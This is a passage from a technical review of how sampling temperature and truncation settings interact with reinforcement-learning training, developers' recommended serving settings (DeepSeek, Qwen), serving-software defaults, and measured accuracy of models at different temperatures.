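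Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. They trained Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 860,000 mathematics problems, and repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The annealed runs had higher pass@16 on all three models, though this advantage shrank when every method trained on 16 rollouts per question. Entropy fell from the beginning under the fixed temperatures, but recovered for a while in the middle of training under annealing. The 7-billion-parameter model needed a minimum temperature of 0.8, because at very low temperatures it tended to produce plausible but wrong solutions.

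The benefit looks much smaller when Zhou and colleagues compare the same method with their own. Annealing from 1.2 to 0.1 beat the best fixed temperature by less than 0.1 points of accuracy on both Qwen3 models, and by 0.1 and 0.4 points of pass@8. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so the true gain may lie between the two sets of results, and it would be unwise to count on a large one.

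### Different temperatures for different tokens and rollouts

Zhuang and colleagues set the temperature at each step according to how uncertain the model is. Their sampler keeps a running list of recent entropies and uses a higher temperature when the next token's entropy is in the upper part of that list, and a lower one otherwise. They reason that high-entropy tokens tend to be turning points in the reasoning, while low-entropy tokens mostly carry facts and routine steps.

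They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 17,000 harder problems and measured results on two years of the AIME competition:

| Training temperature | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, accuracy | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout | 18.0 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 51.7 |
| 1.2 throughout | 17.5 | 57.4 | 10.6 | 53.3 |
| Higher for uncertain tokens | 23.5 | 55.4 | 11.5 | 40.5 |

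Accuracy on single attempts improved on both tests, but on AIME 2025 the model could no longer solve some questions even in 256 attempts, which is odd for a method meant to increase exploration. The base model had a pass@256 of 56.0% on AIME 2024, so none of the three runs did much to widen the range of questions the model could solve on that test.

The method was also less stable with a model that writes longer responses. On DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, its performance kept pace with that of a fixed temperature for 100 steps and then declined sharply, although the training rewards still looked normal. Zhuang and colleagues fixed this by mixing the method with ordinary sampling. They also found that training was better and more stable when the update used the same temperature for each token as the sampler, as the policy gradient requires.

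Another of their experiments gave the rollouts for a single question different temperatures. A mixture from 1.0 to 1.4 matched the fastest single temperature and overtook it at step 95. More surprisingly, one sampler at 1.0 combined with four between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as 1.0 alone. Even with the four hotter samplers at about 3, the final score was 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the best single temperature. The rollouts at 1.0 probably produced nearly all the correct answers, while the hotter ones mostly supplied failures to compare them with. A developer who is unsure of the right temperature can therefore train with a mixture and lose fairly little performance.

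Because entropy tends to fall during training, some experiments raise the temperature as training proceeds. Zhuang and colleagues found that adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a smooth increase, while adding 0.05 every 25 steps did worse, even though both schedules rise at the same average rate. Dang and colleagues tried a smooth rise from 0.9 to 1.5. Its accuracy of 42.8% was slightly higher than that of any fixed temperature they tested, but its pass@8 of 59.7% was the lowest.

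### ROVER's temperature is a different quantity

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called ROVER in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* and tested several values of ρ, a parameter they call temperature. This was not an experiment on the sampler, though it is easy to mistake it for one.

ROVER estimates a value for each token, which is the chance of reaching a correct answer if the model chose that token and then picked every later token at random. In the theory behind the method, the model samples tokens from a softmax of these values divided by ρ, so ρ is a temperature that divides values rather than logits.

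The working version has no separate table of values. It defines the value of a token as

Q = ρ × (log new probability − log old probability)

and trains the model until Q matches a target built from the reward. The log-probability must therefore move by the target divided by ρ. Take a target of 0.5, which is what a correct response earns when half of its group is correct, leaving aside the part of the target that comes from later tokens. At ρ = 1 the token should become 1.65 times as likely, and at ρ = 4 only 1.13 times. At ρ = 0.01 the log-probability should rise by 50, which no token can actually do unless it started out almost impossible. So ρ controls how far a reward should move the model. The rollouts have their own temperature, which is 0.6 in He and colleagues' default training settings.

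Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 300 steps with ρ at 0.01, 1 and 4, and the results were averaged over three mathematics competitions. Setting ρ to 0.01 made the model nearly deterministic, which improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@k. With ρ = 4, entropy stayed constant throughout training and performance suffered. The default was set to 1. In tests on a simpler arithmetic game with a 3-billion-parameter model, a ρ of 0.001 made training severely unstable.

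The pattern resembles the trade-off for rollout temperature, because both parameters affect how quickly a model's outputs narrow to a few answers. But it doesn't establish which sampling temperature a developer should train with or an operator should serve with.

### Samplers that learn from rewards

If the best temperature depends on the model, the question and the stage of training, a developer could let training choose it. Dang and colleagues' method, TAMPO, does this by choosing a temperature for each batch of rollouts from ten candidates between 0.6 and 1.5. After each batch, it calculates how likely each rollout would have been at every candidate temperature. A candidate gains credit if it would have made successful rollouts more likely, and loses credit if it would have made failed ones more likely. TAMPO then draws the next batch's temperature from the candidates with the most credit.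 It needs no extra rollouts because it scores the candidates on those already generated for training.

With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 steps as the fixed-temperature runs, TAMPO reached 44.5% accuracy and 63.8% pass@8, compared with 42.6% and 62.1% for the best fixed temperature. Its temperature settled at about 1.3 after a short warm-up, then gradually fell. But the gain depends on how TAMPO is tuned. When it always chose the temperature with the most credit, accuracy was 40.9%, lower than at any fixed temperature tested. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, TAMPO was also less accurate than a fixed temperature of 1.2, by 1.1 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger.

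Dang and colleagues use the learned temperature chooser only during training. The finished model runs with an ordinary sampler.

Zhou and colleagues' system, Introspective LLM, adds a small network that takes the hidden state as input, which is the list of numbers that the last layer turns into logits. Before each token, the network changes the temperature with a learned probability. If it does, it draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5 from a distribution whose shape is also learned. The sampler then draws the token at the current temperature.

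The same right-or-wrong reward trains the language model and the temperature network. The trainer first updates the language model with the recorded temperatures held fixed, then updates the temperature network with the recorded tokens held fixed. If a response succeeds, both its tokens and the temperatures used to sample them become more likely. The temperature network adds about 0.1% to the size of the smaller model.

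Accuracy was 30.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 40.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model, each about 1 point above the best alternative. Pass@8 rose by 2.1 and 4.3 points, to 61.8% and 73.5%. Entropy stayed higher early in training than at a fixed temperature. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME 2024, where the larger model scored 19.2% and the next best method scored 15.0%. With eight attempts at each of 30 questions, this is 46 correct answers instead of 36.

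As one might expect, the temperatures it learned were higher on harder problems and around words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculation and towards the final answer. But learned temperatures did not always beat a constant one. On the three benchmarks used to test the design, a version that chose one temperature per question did worse than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on the smaller model, and a version that drew a new temperature for every token did worse than the same constant on the larger model.

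Because the network stays active during testing, the reported gains may come from the language model learning more from better rollouts, from better sampling at test time, or from both. Either way, this is the clearest example of a sampler that is part of the model, because an operator who replaced the network with a single temperature would be running a different system from the one its developers trained and measured.

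### Fitting a sampler to a finished model

In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead left finished models unchanged and trained only a sampler. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks that take the hidden state as input at each step. One predicts a temperature, and the other uses that temperature and the hidden state to predict a top-p value.

The training data are the models' own solutions to mathematics problems, with failed ones removed. The two networks learn to choose settings that make the next token in these solutions more likely. A lower temperature helps when that token is already the model's most probable one, and a higher temperature helps when it is ranked further down. Many tokens are easy, and training on all of them would push the predicted temperature towards zero, so Wang and colleagues ignore a large share of the easy ones, for example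 60%.

Top-p's sharp cutoff provides no gradient to train on, so during training, tokens past the cutoff lose weight gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. At the steepness Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, a token keeps 5% of its weight if the running total of probabilities has passed the cutoff by 0.1.

After 400 training steps, they compared AutoDeco with greedy decoding and with a temperature of 1 without top-p. These are the average accuracies over four mathematics tests:

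| Model | Greedy | Temperature 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

The gain was smallest for the Qwen3 model, which doesn't write out long reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that its shorter answers make it less sensitive to sampling settings. The benefit carried over to science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, although the two networks had trained only on mathematics. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points over temperature 1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these other tasks, but their four individual scores give an average gain of 1.6.

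The most informative comparison is between AutoDeco and the best fixed settings, which the researchers found by searching on the test questions themselves. AutoDeco came within one point of those settings on every model and dataset. An operator who knew which values to choose could therefore have gained most of AutoDeco's advantage over temperature 1 with a single temperature and top-p. The best values depended heavily on the task. Llama-Nemotron-8B did best at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics competition, and at 0.3 and 0.6 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

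This is a problem for any developer that fixes one setting for all uses. It also lends some support to letting operators choose the setting, since they know more about their own task than the developer does, although few could run such a search.

AutoDeco also lets users influence the sampler indirectly. Wang and colleagues noticed that the predicted temperature sometimes changed when a prompt asked for more varied or more certain answers, and they trained a version to do this reliably. Across 100 questions, asking for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61. Asking for no randomness also lowered it only modestly, whereas an operator with an ordinary temperature setting could have entered 0.

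## Settings developers trained with and settings they recommend

Few operators will search for the best sampling settings themselves, so most rely on the developer's recommendations. For models with downloadable weights, these usually appear in the model card, a page of documentation that the developer publishes with the weights.

A developer's recommended temperature could be the one used to sample rollouts in training, the one that worked best when the developer tried out the finished model, or the one used for the published benchmark scores. An operator who copies a benchmark setting can hope to reproduce the scores, but another setting might work better. If training had fitted a model closely to its sampler, we would expect the recommended temperature to match the rollout temperature.

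DeepSeek has published enough to make the comparison for several models:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Published benchmarks | Recommended for serving | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | Temperature 1, then 0.7 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | To prevent endless repetition and incoherent text |
| Small models distilled from R1 (January 2025) | None | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.6 | Same as R1 |
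| V3.2 (December 2025) | Top-p, value not stated | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | None |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | Settings "closely aligned" with earlier models | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | None |

### R1 was never trained at 0.6

DeepSeek trained R1 in two rounds of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning its base model on example responses before each. The first round sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1, as R1-Zero's training had. The second lasted 1,700 steps and used a temperature of 0.7, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports that higher temperatures made the model's text incoherent. Since both rounds started from the same base model, the incoherence at higher temperatures in the second round presumably comes from the fine-tuning text or the training questions.

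On R1's model card, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6. Neither training round used 0.6, but the second used 0.7, the top of the recommended range. The effect of a serving temperature depends on its ratio to the training temperature, so serving R1 at 0.6 is roughly like training a model at 1 and serving it at 0.86. This makes R1's output somewhat more predictable than its final rollouts were.

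DeepSeek's recommended setting for R1 matches the one it used for benchmarks. It measured R1's scores at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and in the model card it asks people to follow its recommendations when using the model, "including benchmarking", if they want the expected performance.

DeepSeek did not run the benchmarks with greedy decoding because it made the model repeat itself more, and because scores varied considerably between versions of the model saved at different points in training. Part of that variation comes from the small number of questions. The AIME has 30, so with one greedy response per question, a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. DeepSeek instead sampled 64 responses to each question, 1,920 in all, so one changed answer moves the average by only 0.05 points. This steadier average is a good reason for a tester to use a temperature above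 0, but it matters much less to an operator who needs one answer to each question.

These reasons explain why DeepSeek avoided the extremes. They don't single out 0.6.

The distilled models are the best evidence that 0.6 did not come directly from the rollout temperature. DeepSeek made six of them, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on them, so they have no rollout temperature, yet the model card recommends the same range for the whole R1 series. Fine-tuning normally fits the model's probabilities at temperature 1 to the example text, so sampling at 0.6 makes these models' output more predictable than the text they were trained on.

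In the same list, DeepSeek recommends against using a system prompt, the block of standing instructions that many services place before a conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. The performance DeepSeek expects therefore depends on how people write prompts as well as on the sampler. If recommending a temperature made the sampler part of the trained system, recommending an empty system prompt would make that prompt part of it too.

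### From 0.6 to 1.0

DeepSeek's next recommendations were quite different. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* page in the documentation for SGLang, a program for serving models, gives a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. DeepSeek also ran V3.2's benchmarks at the same temperature.

V3.2 is the clearest case of developers recommending a sampling method they also used in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p was used during reinforcement learning and that the trainer's calculation omitted the tokens top-p excluded. An operator who keeps top-p on therefore samples in broadly the same way as in training. The match might not be exact, because DeepSeek doesn't state the value of p it used in training.

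DeepSeek released V4-Pro on April 23, 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). On the model card, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 for people who run the model themselves. A top-p of 1.0 excludes no tokens, so at these settings the sampler draws from the model's unmodified probabilities unless another restriction applies. DeepSeek doesn't explain on the card why these settings differ from those it recommended for R1.

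The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) doesn't state a rollout temperature either. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning settings "closely aligned with our prior research". It may have trained them at the temperature of 1 used in R1's first round, which would match its recommendation for V4-Pro, but this is a guess.

The specialists are also not the released model. DeepSeek combined more than ten of them into one by on-policy distillation. The combined model, called the student, writes its own responses, and the trainer compares its next-token probabilities with those of the specialists. For one specialist E, the quantity to reduce is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's:

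D = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / π_E(a))

Here π(a) is the student's probability for token a, π_E(a) is the specialist's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Training can therefore correct every token's probability at once, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the token the sampler drew.

In the three-token example at T = 1, the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the specialist gives them 0.73, 0.26 and 0.01, reducing D changes the student's logits by +0.14, +0.04 and −0.19, times the learning rate, whichever token the sampler drew. The largest change is to C, an unlikely token to which the student gives too much probability. Such training could lower the probability of the unlikely, bad tokens that top-p otherwise removes, which might be why DeepSeek could recommend a top-p of 1.0. DeepSeek doesn't make this argument.

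DeepSeek matched other parts of V4's training to the way it serves the model. The rollouts used the same compressed, low-precision weights as the deployed model, so that it would behave the same during sampling as it does online. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties, but the model card recommends the same temperature for every amount of reasoning.

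The recommendation changed again within four months. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a hosting company's copy of the card for the August 2026 version, keeps the temperature at 1.0 but recommends a top-p of 0.95 for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Top-p stays at 1.0 for everything else. NVIDIA lists the same agent settings for the new version's coding-agent benchmarks, so the advice for agents again matches the settings used in the benchmarks. An agent may draw far more tokens in one task than a chatbot does in one reply, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so it would make sense to exclude the least likely tokens for agents first.

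Together AI, another hosting company, warns its customers that lower temperatures can make V4-Pro's reasoning collapse and its answers worse. For shorter output, it recommends capping the number of tokens instead of lowering the temperature. The warning is stronger than any claim on DeepSeek's own model card, and Together AI offers no measurements to support it.

V4-Pro at its recommended temperature of 1.0 may be no more random than R1 at 0.6. The two would be equally predictable if V4-Pro's logits were 1.67 times as spread out as R1's. Longer reinforcement learning tends to spread logits out because it concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so V4-Pro's training may have sharpened its distribution as much as the lower temperature sharpens R1's. Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm this from the recommended temperatures alone.

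For every model in the table, DeepSeek recommends the temperature it used for its published scores. But R1's recommended temperature differs from both of its rollout temperatures, and the later reports don't give a rollout temperature. The recommendations are therefore good evidence of the temperatures at which DeepSeek tested its models, but fairly weak evidence that training made the models depend on those temperatures.

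### One model, several recommended settings

Alibaba's Qwen team gives different settings for different uses of the same weights. Its Qwen3.6 models reason before answering unless the operator turns this off. Interfaze reproduces the card for the version with 27 billion parameters, and FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* does the same for a version with 35 billion. Between them they give these settings:

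| Use | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| Reasoning on, precise coding such as web development | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| Reasoning off | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.5 |

The first two rows suggest that a model has no single proper temperature. Both rows are for the same weights with reasoning on, yet the recommended temperature drops from 1.0 to 0.6 for coding. Qwen could have trained on coding questions at 0.6 and on everything else at 1.0, but a simpler explanation is that the team tried out the finished model and decided that precise coding needs less variety. This fits the AutoDeco experiments, in which the best fixed setting depended heavily on the task.

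A developer's own recommendations can be inconsistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on Qwen's page for the 35-billion-parameter model, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the model card recommended two different settings for reasoning tasks with the reasoning mode off. One part of the card gave a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and another gave 1.0 and 40, both with a temperature of 1.0. This may be only an editing mistake, but it is a reason not to assume that every value on a model card comes from careful measurement.

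The presence penalty in the last row departs further from the model's own probabilities than a change of temperature does. The sampler normally subtracts the penalty from the logit of every token that has already appeared. Suppose A has appeared in the text and B and C have not. With a penalty of 1.5, A's logit falls from 2 to 0.5, and at T = 1 the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. This makes B the most likely token, which no change of temperature could do.

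In its documentation for an earlier model, Qwen3-Instruct-2507, Qwen suggests adjusting the presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce repetition, but warns that a higher value may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly worse performance. Languages mix because most common English words have already appeared in a long response and carry the penalty, which gives unused words from other languages an advantage.

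Qwen presents the penalty as a remedy that operators can adjust, which suggests that it was added after training. A developer could account for a penalty by including it in the probabilities it uses in training, as DeepSeek did with top-p. Otherwise the sampler draws from a distribution that was never rewarded in training. Qwen itself recommends departing from the model's probabilities, and accepts some loss of quality in exchange for less repetition.

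### The file of defaults

Operators can end up with the developer's settings without reading the model card, because many models on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most downloadable models, come with a small file called generation_config.json that serving software can read when it loads the model. In R1's file, DeepSeek turns sampling on and sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95. The other entries identify the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and the version of the software library.

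vLLM, the inference engine introduced earlier, can also run as a server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the server applies the model's generation_config.json by default if the file exists. An operator who downloads R1, starts the server and sends a question without any sampling settings therefore gets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. To go back to vLLM's own defaults, the operator has to add the option "--generation-config vllm" when starting the server.

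This was a deliberate change. An earlier version of vLLM ignored the developer's settings file unless the operator asked for it. Comments in that version's example program, *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, explain that this kept the behaviour the same as in previous versions. Two operators running different versions of vLLM can therefore get different distributions of text from identical weights and requests. Anyone who compares benchmark scores from two such servers may mistake the sampler's effect for a difference between models.

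Hosting companies also use the file. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* directs customers to generation_config.json, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as an example, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. If the file doesn't define a setting, Together AI passes no value for it. Some files do omit settings. For example, the file for a model uploaded by the Hugging Face user darrow8 turns sampling on but sets no temperature, so the serving software determines the temperature.

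Serving software usually applies the user's values first, then those in the model's file, then its own defaults. Modular, which makes another serving system, documents this order. The software fills in each setting separately, so operators can get a combination they didn't intend. If an operator requests a temperature of 1 from R1 without setting top-p, the server still applies the file's top-p of 0.95. The result is neither DeepSeek's recommended setting nor plain sampling at temperature 1.

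Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, was an extreme case. Its configuration file set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1, so only the most likely token could be sampled. Operators who raised the temperature on a vLLM server saw no effect, because the server still applied the file's top-k.

The file also holds only one value for each setting, so it can't include both of Qwen3.6's temperatures or both top-p values for the August version of V4-Pro. An operator who relies on it will therefore get a setting that differs from the developer's recommendation for some tasks. Some users try to fix a model's behaviour by changing the file. In *Update generation_config.json*, chriswritescode proposed a change to one model's file to stop the model from looping on SGLang servers, then closed the request.

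The developer's sampling settings ship with the weights, but only as defaults that any value in the request overrides. This protects the operator's choices, including old ones that no longer suit the model. An operator who set a temperature of 0.6 in their own software for R1, then replaced R1 with V4-Pro, would go on sampling at 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0. In the three-token example, A would be 5.3 times as likely as B instead of 2.7 times, and nothing in the server's normal behaviour would alert the operator.

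## Accuracy and behaviour of finished models at other settings

An operator who keeps R1's temperature of 0.6 after switching to V4-Pro may lose anywhere from no accuracy to a lot. Researchers measure such losses by holding a model's weights fixed and changing only the sampler.

### Reinforcement learning can make a model less sensitive

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became more random and less coherent. The trained model's performance stayed "relatively stable across different temperature settings". The researchers used 0.6 in their main experiments because both models reasoned best there. The trained model's stability is compatible with the link reported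 in *SimpleRL-Zoo* between training temperature and best test temperature, as long as temperatures near the best one work almost as well.

The stability probably comes largely from lower entropy. Yue and colleagues compared the output entropy of Qwen2.5-7B with that of its trained version. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the base model's entropy was about 0.47 at a temperature of 0.6, while the trained version's was only 0.22. They had to raise the trained version's temperature to 0.9 to roughly match the base model's entropy.

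This comparison was meant to explain why the trained model solved fewer different questions than the base model when both had many attempts. Lower entropy explained only part of the gap, since the trained model did slightly better at the higher temperature but still fell short of the base model. If training had simply multiplied every logit by 1.5, the trained model at a temperature of 0.9 would have behaved exactly like the base model at 0.6. Training must also have changed which tokens the model favours, which changing the temperature can't reverse.

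A rough calculation shows why a model with sharper token probabilities tolerates higher temperatures. Suppose that at every step a model has one good token and 50,000 bad ones, each with a logit 20 lower. At T = 1 the bad tokens have a combined probability of about 0.0001, so a 500-token response avoids them all 95% of the time. At T = 1.3 their combined probability is about 0.01, and only 0.6% of responses avoid them. With a logit gap of 30, 99.8% of responses would avoid them at T = 1.3, and the rate wouldn't fall to 0.6% until T = 1.95.

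Real models often have several good tokens to choose from, and training doesn't widen every gap equally. Entropy depends mostly on the few likeliest tokens, but the damage in this example comes from thousands of very unlikely ones. A model with low entropy could therefore still break down at a moderately high temperature.

The developers' warnings mostly concern other models, and often lower temperatures. DeepSeek's warning about R1 applies to temperatures below 0.5 or above 0.7. Together AI's warning about V4-Pro and Google's advice to leave Gemini 3 at 1.0 both concern temperatures below 1.0. The clearest contrast that Yue and colleagues found was above 1.0, so it doesn't refute any of these warnings.

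### Above the usual settings

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 school-level word problems from GSM8K and 50 harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times each. The prompts asked for written working, but models with a separate reasoning mode ran with it off. Between 0.7 and 1.3, with no tokens discarded, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. These are the MMLU-Pro scores of six of the models, in percent:

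| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 |

The 95% intervals for the drops from 0.7 to 1.3 extend roughly 7 to 11 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. When La Rosa reran Hermes-3, it scored 42.7% at both 0.7 and 1.0, so the apparent loss between those settings disappeared, but the drop at 1.3 remained.

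At a temperature of 1.3, the six fragile models more often failed to give an answer, rather than giving more wrong ones. The share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. In the examples La Rosa prints, the text starts sensibly, then turns into a string of unrelated words that continues to the end. The sturdier models also failed at higher temperatures. By 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro.

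Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy when the temperature was raised. This is good evidence that later training affects how far an operator can safely raise the temperature, but it doesn't show which part of that training made the difference.

Discarding unlikely tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy, but how much depended on the method. At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7% on MMLU-Pro without truncation, averaged over four levels of numerical precision. Top-p at 0.95 raised this to 16%, and top-k at 40 raised it to 27%. A rule that keeps only tokens whose logits lie within one standard deviation of the highest raised it to 49%. Top-p reached 38% when the software applied it before temperature, because it then removed unlikely tokens before temperature increased their probability. The same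 temperature and top-p settings could therefore give very different results in different serving software.

Reasoning models may be more fragile because their responses are longer. La Rosa ran one small check on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using 25 questions from each benchmark and two responses per question. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 56% at temperature 0.7 to 46% at 1.3, a loss of 10 points (interval 2 to 20). Accuracy on GSM8K didn't fall.

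Some reasoning models tolerate higher temperatures than others. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts. Most kept producing valid outputs up to 1.5, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was already failing at that temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reports that the developers of Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning, suggest running it at 1.4.

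### Below the usual settings

Small reasoning models seem to lose accuracy on mathematics when the temperature is very low. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, including two that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9. The best scores came at higher temperatures, and a model's score changed by up to 15 points over the range. Varying top-p at a fixed temperature of 0.8 changed scores by up to 8 points.

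Chance accounts for some of this. Two of the three benchmarks are very small, and Hochlehnert and colleagues report that scores vary by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changes. They averaged ten runs at each temperature on those two benchmarks. If a single run is typically off by 6 points, an average of ten is off by about 2. The best and worst of eleven such averages would then differ by about 6 points even if temperature had no effect, so chance alone could produce a 5-point change but probably not a 15-point one.

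For the distilled models, these results support DeepSeek's warning against very low temperatures more strongly than its upper limit of 0.7. However, top-p was on throughout and may have prevented damage at temperatures near 1.0.

Larger models have shown smaller effects. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems, giving it each problem with two prompts. With reasoning on, the model answered 42, 44, 43 and 43 of the 78 correctly at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Salah and Muneer recommend 0.4 to 0.7 for the simpler prompt, but this rests on a difference of two or three problems, with one response to each. A sample this small could also miss a real effect of several percentage points.

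*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) has a much larger sample but tests factual recall rather than mathematics. Its 1,094 questions concern facts on which published sources disagree, and a complete answer must give every documented version. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen models answered every question at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model, and no change was statistically significant.

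One of those models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for which Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 on general tasks. Lowering the temperature to 0 did no measurable harm. Failed answers, which included responses the model never completed, were slightly less common at 0 for three of the four models, so looping can't have been common. However, the answers were at most three sentences long, and a temperature of 0 may cause more problems in a long proof or program.

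Heavy compression may make a model more sensitive to temperature. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits each. The model scored 60.6% under greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6, and it looped less at 0.6. Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, scored 16 to 17% at either setting. La Rosa found that milder compression didn't change which models were fragile at high temperatures.

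### What operators' reports about Gemini 3 can show

Some operators say that Gemini 3 models write better code at a low temperature, which Google advises against. These are uncontrolled case reports. The person judging the code usually knows the setting, may have changed the prompt as well, and often has only a few results to compare.

Suppose a model completes 70% of an operator's coding tasks at either temperature. If the operator tries ten tasks at each, the model will complete at least two more at the low temperature 23% of the time. People who see an improvement are also more likely to write about it than people who see no change.

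A few working programs in these reports are enough to show that a low temperature doesn't always break these models, but not that it improves accuracy on average. An improvement is plausible, because Qwen recommends a lower temperature for precise coding than for general tasks. Lower temperatures also make repeated outputs more alike, which an operator may reasonably count as better quality even if the success rate is the same.

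In a controlled comparison on mental imagery problems, *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro's results at temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0. This is evidence against a large effect of temperature on those problems, but it doesn't show whether temperature matters for code.

### One attempt or many

An operator who can check answers automatically, for instance by running tests on a program, can sample many responses and keep one that works. This can change which temperature is best. Suppose a benchmark has one easy question and one hard one, with these chances of success on each attempt:

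| Setting | Easy question | Hard question | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 82% |
| Higher temperature | 70% | 3% | 36.5% | 98% |

With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the easy question at either temperature, so only the hard question matters.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 responses per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one under greedy decoding. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature on all five benchmarks. But different hard questions were solved at different temperatures. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, the share of questions solved was 7.3 points higher with the pooled responses from every temperature than with the 1,024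 responses at 0.6.

The pool contained about twelve times as many responses, which alone might explain the gain. To check, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 responses at a single temperature for each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions. The extra responses produced no additional solutions with valid reasoning, whereas pooling temperatures solved two more questions.

Some of the apparent differences between temperatures could be due to chance. In one case study, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 responses at 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If both temperatures were equally good, two successes would come from the same temperature half the time.

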